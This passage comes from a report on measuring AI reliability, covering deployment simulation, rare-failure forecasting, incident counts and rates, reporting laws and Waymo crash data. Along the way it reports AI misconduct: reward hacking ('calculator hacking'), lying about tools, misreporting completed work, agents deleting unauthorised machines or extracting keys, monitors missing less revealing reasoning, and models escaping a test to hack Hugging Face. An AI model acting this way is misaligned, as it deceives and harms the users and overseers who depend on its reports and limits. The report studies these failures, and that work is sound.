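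Figures from real use are lower still. Naam calculates that 80% horizons converted from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for the same models on its internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google reports. Some of the gap may come from the conversion, and some from real requests that nobody could have completed. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that no tested model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

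A longer horizon makes a deployment more reliable if the company keeps giving the agent tasks of the same length, but not if the tasks grow as fast as the horizon. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon doubles from 40 hours to 80. On Ord's model, its failure rate on 8-hour tasks falls from 13% to 7%. If the company gives it 16-hour tasks instead, the failure rate stays at 13% and each failure wastes twice as much work. Splitting a long task into shorter ones lets a person catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, but without such checks it doesn't help, because the agent still has to succeed at every part.

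Like pass^k, a time horizon counts failures without measuring how much harm they cause. It also covers only malfunction, although a longer horizon increases the harm that misuse and misaligned behaviour could do. An agent that can finish a week of legitimate work unaided may also be able to finish a week of criminal work.

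## Estimating failure rates before release

Before a company releases a model, it needs to know how often the model will fail on real user requests. Benchmarks and time horizons can't measure that rate, because testers choose the tasks. *Deployment simulation*, which OpenAI described in June 2026, estimates the rate by using the unreleased model to rerun real conversations.

### How deployment simulation works

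Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message, without details that identify the user, and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
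4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have another AI model grade the responses. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the two rates.

For example, if the grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated responses for harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Because the messages are a random sample, routine and unusual requests appear about as often as they did in recent use.

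Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary chat.

The main test compared forecast and real rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 Thinking, ranging from hateful content to lying about tool use. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before the model's release and replaced them on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the real rates the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, although the model was already in use.

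### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
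|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI says the method's largest errors are roughly tenfold, but the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. A company that would accept at most 5 cases per 100,000 would have released the model based on that forecast, and then seen seven times its limit.

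Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was better than OpenAI's existing tests at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Those tests use "challenging prompts" that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures from any of the models and so predicted no change. Excluding those three cases narrows the simulation's lead to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

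Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so that assumption was often nearly right. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Categories with changes that large matter most for a release decision, but the company doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

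To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors persisted, so changes in what users asked could not explain them. The main cause was that the simulated environment differed from the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated responses through different software from the live service, a difference they have since corrected.

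Agreement between the forecast and the rate measured after release doesn't show that either is correct, since the same grader produces both. A grader that misses half of all lies will miss them both before and after release, so the forecast will look just as accurate. For several behaviours, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, for example to tell a lie from a mistake, and it would become less reliable if that reasoning became less informative in future models.

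OpenAI now regularly publishes these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer cases of the model misrepresenting the work it had completed. It also said it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation since making them. Outsiders can hold a developer to its forecasts only if the developer keeps its method stable until the forecasts can be compared with real use.

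### Finding a new kind of failure

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI regards this as *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Someone would have had to think of calculator hacking before they could write a test for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the search would have found the behaviour before release. GPT-5.1 produced it when writing new responses, so the older model's conversations didn't need to contain it.

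It was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common. Finding it is therefore only weak evidence that the search would find something rarer or better hidden. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 responses. To reach that figure, they assumed that their search finds any behaviour that appears at least ten times in roughly 700,000 conversations.

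### The detection floor

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a rate of one in 200,000, a sample of 200,000 responses would contain one example on average, and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

A behaviour that occurs at a rate just below this floor could be missed in the simulation and still occur almost 5,000 times a day, or 1.8 million times a year, on a service that handles a billion messages a day. That rate may be tolerable for mildly rude replies but not for usable instructions for a biological weapon. The earlier example limit of one severe harm in 100 million actions is 500 times lower than the floor.

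A larger simulation could detect rarer failures, but detecting a behaviour that occurs once in 100 million responses would take 300 million responses and an extremely accurate grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 100,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would still miss failures that arise only when a new model can do things that nobody asked the old one to do.

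### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To test realism, a further model saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Choosing the simulated session 50% of the time would mean that it could not tell them apart. It did so 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them.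 The figure was about 42% in OpenAI's later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. In one real case, the agent had permission to delete three virtual machines but could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

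OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. One flagged response extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the monitor reads the model's reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Astra also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions.

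The monitor never assigned its highest severity level, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, Astra could still take such an action in up to one in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor never misses one. OpenAI also cautions that simulations of its own staff's work do not directly measure safety for outside customers.

### Public conversations as a substitute

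Outside researchers can't repeat these simulations because they don't have the private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, could be used instead. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for rough estimates but weak for choosing between similar models.

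*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to the real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. Grading without the models' reasoning, as an outsider would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold.

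WildChat was much less useful for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks, which are rare in its mostly short conversations. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others. That figure can't be on the same scale as their 3.6-fold average, so the size of the gap is unclear, but its direction is expected. An outside auditor could use WildChat to check a chatbot, but would need newer public data to check an agent.

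### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Engineers use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, for problems such as estimating the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a much shorter record. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, applied it to AI models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

A model can respond differently to the same query, so a query it refuses at first may produce dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Even if no test query produces the behaviour, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and evaluators can extrapolate the pattern among the highest ones to a larger number of queries.

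If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, the scaling relation is:

**−ln Q(n) = C ÷ nᵏ**

C and k are constants that Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose Q is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for 100 queries and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for 1,000. The exponent's magnitude has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the relation implies that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. For 100,000 queries it would be about 1.8, so the most dangerous query would work about once in 60 attempts.

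Jones and colleagues tested the relation on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. To save computing, most of the tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence of instructions rather than any useful answer.

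The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 queries were that close 86% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000.

The extreme-value method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the test queries. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. The difference was larger for forecasts of how many queries would exceed an elicitation probability that almost none had exceeded in the test. The extreme-value forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven, and the bell-curve forecasts by a factor of thousands.

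Jones and colleagues never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond their test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six, though they think forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. Only ten data points determine the slope, and an error in it would grow over that distance. The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, which may not hold when attackers adapt.

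### Other ways to measure rare failures

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address that work's reliance on the probability of a fixed sentence. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 50 of 500 attempts, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original model's rate is then about one in 10,000. Estimating a rate that low would ordinarily take many thousands of attempts.

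This technique, called *importance sampling*, matched ordinary repeated sampling on five small open models with 10 to 20 times fewer attempts. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, could greatly change the risk. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. A low failure rate on one version of a question is therefore poor evidence about other versions.

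They then used extreme-value theory to accurately forecast the worst risk among questions they had set aside. This supports the general approach of Jones and colleagues, but forecasting from 30% of the questions to the other 70% is a much easier test. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event using only the model's answers. The method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. At each stage, the program searches near the prompts that came closest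 to the rare event, so it can estimate the probability with as few as 200 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only for excessively long or repetitive answers. Their prompts were artificial sequences of word fragments, chosen because the probabilities of these sequences are easy to calculate. The results allow a fair comparison between models, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

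## Incident counts and incident rates

Some failures appear only after release. AI companies can look for them in their own logs, but outsiders mostly depend on public databases of *incidents*, events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The number of recorded incidents has risen quickly, but the count can rise because people use AI more or report more of its failures, even if AI is not becoming less reliable.

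### How the databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on people who submit news articles, court filings and other public records, which human editors then review. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. The count therefore depends partly on how much time a small group spends looking for incidents. An entry does not prove that AI caused harm, because inclusion usually depends on what someone has alleged.

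The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically groups news articles about the same event and uses language models to sort the groups into incidents, *hazards* (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Because it groups articles over only four days, a lawsuit reported months later can create a second entry for the same event.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. It rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten kinds of harm. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed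 with each other, which is a low standard. The MIT AI Risk Repository also tags about half of all incidents as intentional, so the total incident count includes both deliberate misuse and accidents.

### What the counts show

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, and its recent average was above 300. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that the AI Incident Database probably undercounts incidents, especially where there is less media coverage, and that its editors keep adding incidents to past years.

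Later figures continue to rise. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, compared with 108 between November and January. The OECD monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September, up from 14,530 in May. A British observatory that tracks cases of AI escaping control logged 306 in July, nearly double June's 158, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

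Not all 148 entries record incidents from those three months. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that many came from a review of older reports, and one concerns an arrest in 2021. Atherton, an editor of the database, had also searched Kosovo's local news for earlier incidents that foreign media had missed. The resulting cluster of entries reflects that search and is little evidence of how common AI incidents are in Kosovo.

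Entries also vary widely in size. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which counts as one incident, while two delivery robots that each crashed into a Chicago bus shelter count as two. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the size of an entry among the unsettled questions, along with whether a repeated failure is one incident or many and what separates a near miss from an incident.

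### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

**reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share reported**

Here, "harm rate" means the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. In the following invented example, reports more than triple while the harm rate falls by 40%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harmful events per million tasks | 10 | 6 |
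| Harmful events | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 180 |

The second and last rows each leave out something important when read alone. A journalist who saw only the last row would conclude that AI had become much more dangerous. The developer could publish only the second row and say that its system had become safer, although it harmed 800 more people or companies than the year before.

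By the same calculation, the 55% rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database is weak evidence of how the harm rate changed. If use of AI tripled between 2024 and 2025 and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the harm rate fell by about half. If the share reported also halved, the harm rate barely changed.

The share of incidents reported can change a great deal without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass. Somebody has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database's maintainers have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. If half of incidents pass each stage, about 1.6% reach the database. If 60% pass each stage, 4.7% do, so the count triples with no change in harm. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer is much more likely to be counted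 than harm from a credit-scoring system that slowly disadvantages people in certain postcodes.

Counts from inside AI companies have a similar problem, because they depend partly on how much each company tests. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour by models, most with no known harm outside the companies. Some cases came from real use and others from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, of which companies run hundreds of thousands or more. A company that doubles its testing will tend to find twice as many cases, so comparing companies by their totals would penalise those that test the most.

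### Choosing a denominator

Incident databases do not record exposure, or how much a system is used, so their counts alone do not give incident rates. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this missing denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Self-driving cars are the main exception, because regulators can count crashes per mile. For most other AI systems, nobody outside the developer knows the amount of use, which can be measured in several ways.

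| Denominator | What the rate tells people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How likely a person is to be affected | Ignores how much each person uses the system |
| Messages | How often a chatbot's answer does harm | Counts a greeting the same as a medical question |
| Agent actions | How often an agent's action does harm | Falls if agents split the same work into more actions |
| Deployments | How many organisations have trouble | Counts a small trial the same as a national service |

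Incident rates can move in opposite directions depending on the denominator. Suppose a company has a million users in each of two years, but its agents' actions rise from 100 million to a billion and harmful events rise from 100 to 200. Harmful events per user have doubled, while harmful events per action have fallen by 80%. An engineer checking whether the agent has improved needs the rate per action, while a regulator checking whether customers are safer needs the rate per user.

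Santoro describes the same choice in hospitals. A regulator could divide harm to patients by the number of AI outputs, the number of decisions in which a clinician responded to a recommendation, or the number of visits in which AI was active. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, many of which no clinician sees, so the rate per output would look far lower than the rate per visit. Santoro favours breaking the rate down by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment, since an average can conceal harm to one group. Even with a rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision, a regulator would still need a comparison with similar patients treated without AI to show that AI caused those outcomes.

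The denominator of an incident rate should include only cases in which the harm could occur. To measure how often its chatbot mishandles conversations with suicidal users, a company should divide the number of mishandled conversations by the total number of those conversations. If it divided by all conversations, the rate would fall whenever more students asked for help with homework.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. But that share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits, so it is poor evidence about safety.

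### A test against mandatory reports

Public health agencies often have to act on incomplete data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts these agencies' methods to AI. It defines six phases for a type of incident: no evidence of it, rare, rapidly expanding, persistent without effective controls, persistent but controlled, and rare because controls work. A regulator might only watch a rare type but investigate one that is expanding.

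Abraham and colleagues tested whether public databases can reveal the phase by applying the same classification rules to two records of self-driving car incidents. The AI Incident Database held between zero and four incidents a month. California's collision register, to which companies must report collisions within ten days, recorded up to 22 a month.

The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

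**(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Reporting delays do not explain the result, because shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant correlation.

The test somewhat understated how well the database matches California's register. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, and those months could not match because the register was never in the "no evidence" phase. In the other 39 months, the two records agreed about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth expected by chance. That agreement is better, but still far too weak to guide a regulator. The two sources also record different things, because a minor scrape goes into California's register but seldom makes the news.

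Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports themselves, using what they knew about the industry. They identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The last two matched important changes in risk that the statistics had found in California's data. They conclude that experts can get more from the database than a statistical model can. The evidence for this is thin because they already knew the industry's history, nobody measured their agreement with California's data in the same way, and they mainly identified changes in the number of cars on the road. A fairer test would give unfamiliar incidents to experts who had not seen the outcome.

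The study also covered deepfakes. No official record of their use exists, so it counted how many people had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted figures show a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, a year before the raw incident count surged. But bookmarks measure interest in the tools, not how much they are used, and one person can make thousands of deepfakes with a single tool.

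### Classifying trends by use and harm rate

Mengesha and colleagues propose a simpler system that asks only whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling.

| Exposure | Harm rate | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating |
| Rising | Falling | Mitigating |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating |
| Falling | Falling | Receding |

Analysts begin with a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. They then estimate exposure and harm for two periods. Comparing periods cancels out a constant bias, so a source that always misses 90% of cases can still show correctly that cases have doubled. If the evidence is too weak to establish the trend in exposure or harm, the answer is "unclassifiable".

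Mengesha and colleagues' main example concerns American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. They estimate that such users had 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, of which 2.4 million and 4 million were harmful. Harm rose by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33% and the trend counts as "mitigating".

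By contrast, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general trends, three individual cases remained from the OECD's 77 entries for 2025.

The estimates of harm are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations. The true number of bad responses could therefore be far below 4 million. The downward trend is more believable than the totals, because the same exaggeration probably affects both years. After allowing for uncertainty, the method gives a 59% chance of "mitigating", 32% of "unclassifiable" and 10% of "escalating". The "mitigating" label could also mislead, since the estimated number of bad conversations still grew by 1.6 million.

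The approach works less well for misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in two further examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers do not report how often they try and most failed attacks leave no public record. For example, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of AI-assisted cyberattacks, has 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, but only 57 of its 289 attacks since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The count would rise if there were more attacks, if attackers used AI more, or if security firms took more interest.

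### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting could raise the share of incidents that reach the authorities and make that share more stable. The EU's AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*, which involve death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, report to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office.

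The duty on developers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Santoro wrote in April 2026 that the duty for high-risk systems would start in August 2026, but the European Commission had already proposed postponing many of the rules for such systems. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. It also calls for them to monitor models after release but, according to Mengesha and colleagues, does not specify how to analyse the data.

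California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers only a handful of leading developers, who must report *critical safety incidents*. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that incidents usually qualify only if harm has already occurred. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. However, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can be reportable before anyone is hurt. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting.

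In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A count of legally reportable incidents would therefore have missed one of the year's best-known AI failures. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

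These laws will also do little to improve public statistics. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the EU nor California has to publish the individual reports, and that the EU reports go to different bodies, which have no duty to combine them. The laws don't require companies to report a denominator with each incident either.

### Harm that builds up gradually

Gomez and colleagues tested a set of reporting criteria on ten cases and found that it worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, but poorly for harm that consists of many small events. At the peak, for example, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images of people per hour without their consent. One image might count as moderate harm, but together the images cause severe harm. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause, and Gomez and colleagues recommend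 doing the same for AI.

Other harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has said that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Many of them would be in crisis anyway, so this figure does not measure how many ChatGPT has harmed. But if ChatGPT makes even a small share of them worse, it could harm many people without producing a single reportable event. Lowering the reporting threshold would not solve the problem, because a rule that treated any such harm as an incident would always be triggered, and regulators would soon ignore it.

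Gomez and colleagues instead propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which resembles how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed a set level. AI developers would first agree on definitions, because OpenAI's "risk factors" do not match the categories in Anthropic's studies of its own users. They would then measure each harm continuously and report when it rose sharply, kept rising over a set period or crossed a fixed limit.

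A reporting rule that uses the previous month as its baseline can miss a gradual rise in harm. If a company must report only when the share of affected users is 20% higher than in the previous month, a rise of 5% a month would never trigger a report, even though the share would be about 80% higher after a year. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it, and setting it at today's level would treat existing harm as acceptable. Regulators would also need to track the total number of affected users, which could rise with use even if the share stayed below the limit.

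Most of the necessary data belongs to the developers, who have the least incentive to report bad news. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting for this reason. They also expect reliable baselines to require sustained data collection, probably across several companies.

### What a usable incident rate needs

An incident rate first needs a fixed definition of an incident, so that figures from different years are comparable. For coding agents, an incident might be any deletion or change of data that the user had forbidden. The rate also needs severity bands with observable limits, such as whether the user recovered the data and how much the loss cost. Low agreement among the MIT tracker's experts suggests that general labels such as "serious" are not enough. The denominator could be the number of actions by agents that had permission to change data.

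The remaining requirement is an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. Other industries have made such estimates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study estimating that 91% of commercial aircraft collisions with wildlife are reported to the US aviation regulator.

One way to make such an estimate is to compare two lists, as biologists do to count animals and epidemiologists do to count cases of disease. If one list has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 30 appear on both, then the first list contains 20% of the incidents on the second. If it contains the same share of all incidents, there are about 1,000 in total. This method assumes that the lists are independent, but AI incident databases draw on much of the same news coverage, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With 60 shared incidents,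 the same calculation would give only 500.

A developer can do better by checking a random sample of its own logs. Suppose users report 40 forbidden deletions in 200 million agent actions, and the sample suggests that these are between 25% and 75% of the total. The true number is then between about 53 and 160, or 0.27 to 0.8 per million actions. If the share reported could lie anywhere in that range each year, the developer could not be sure that half as many reports meant any improvement. Checking more logs would narrow the range and give an early warning if users stopped reporting.

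## Self-driving cars as a measured case

Incident rates are a better indicator of reliability for self-driving cars than for any other use of AI. In the United States, companies must report driverless cars' crashes, one large operator publishes its mileage, and public records show how often human drivers crash on similar roads. Nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet.

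### What companies must report

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes in which automation was active within the previous 30 seconds. At first its Standing General Order covered even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside entering a car park. The third version, in force since 16 June 2025, sets minimum damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. The number of reported crashes can therefore fall after that date without any improvement in driving. Companies also no longer have to report a crash involving an ordinary car with driver assistance just because the car needed towing, a change that Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises.

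The order does not require companies to report miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

California's new rules, approved in April 2026, go further. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies must report total miles as well as crashes, and keep reporting crashes even if the federal government drops its order. A company must also drive 50,000 miles with a human driver on board before it can test an ordinary-sized car without one. This minimum shows little about safety by itself, because by the rule of three, even 50,000 miles without a crash would only rule out rates above 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human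 rate on city streets. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026) notes that the rules also require a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash left 736 usable reports.

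Human drivers don't report most minor scrapes, so the researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, counting "maybe" as yes. Of the 159 crashes that qualified, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles.

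| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Waymo car hits a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
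| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction of 68% is well supported, but the result for pedestrians depends on one crash and the result for cyclists on three. Results also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.

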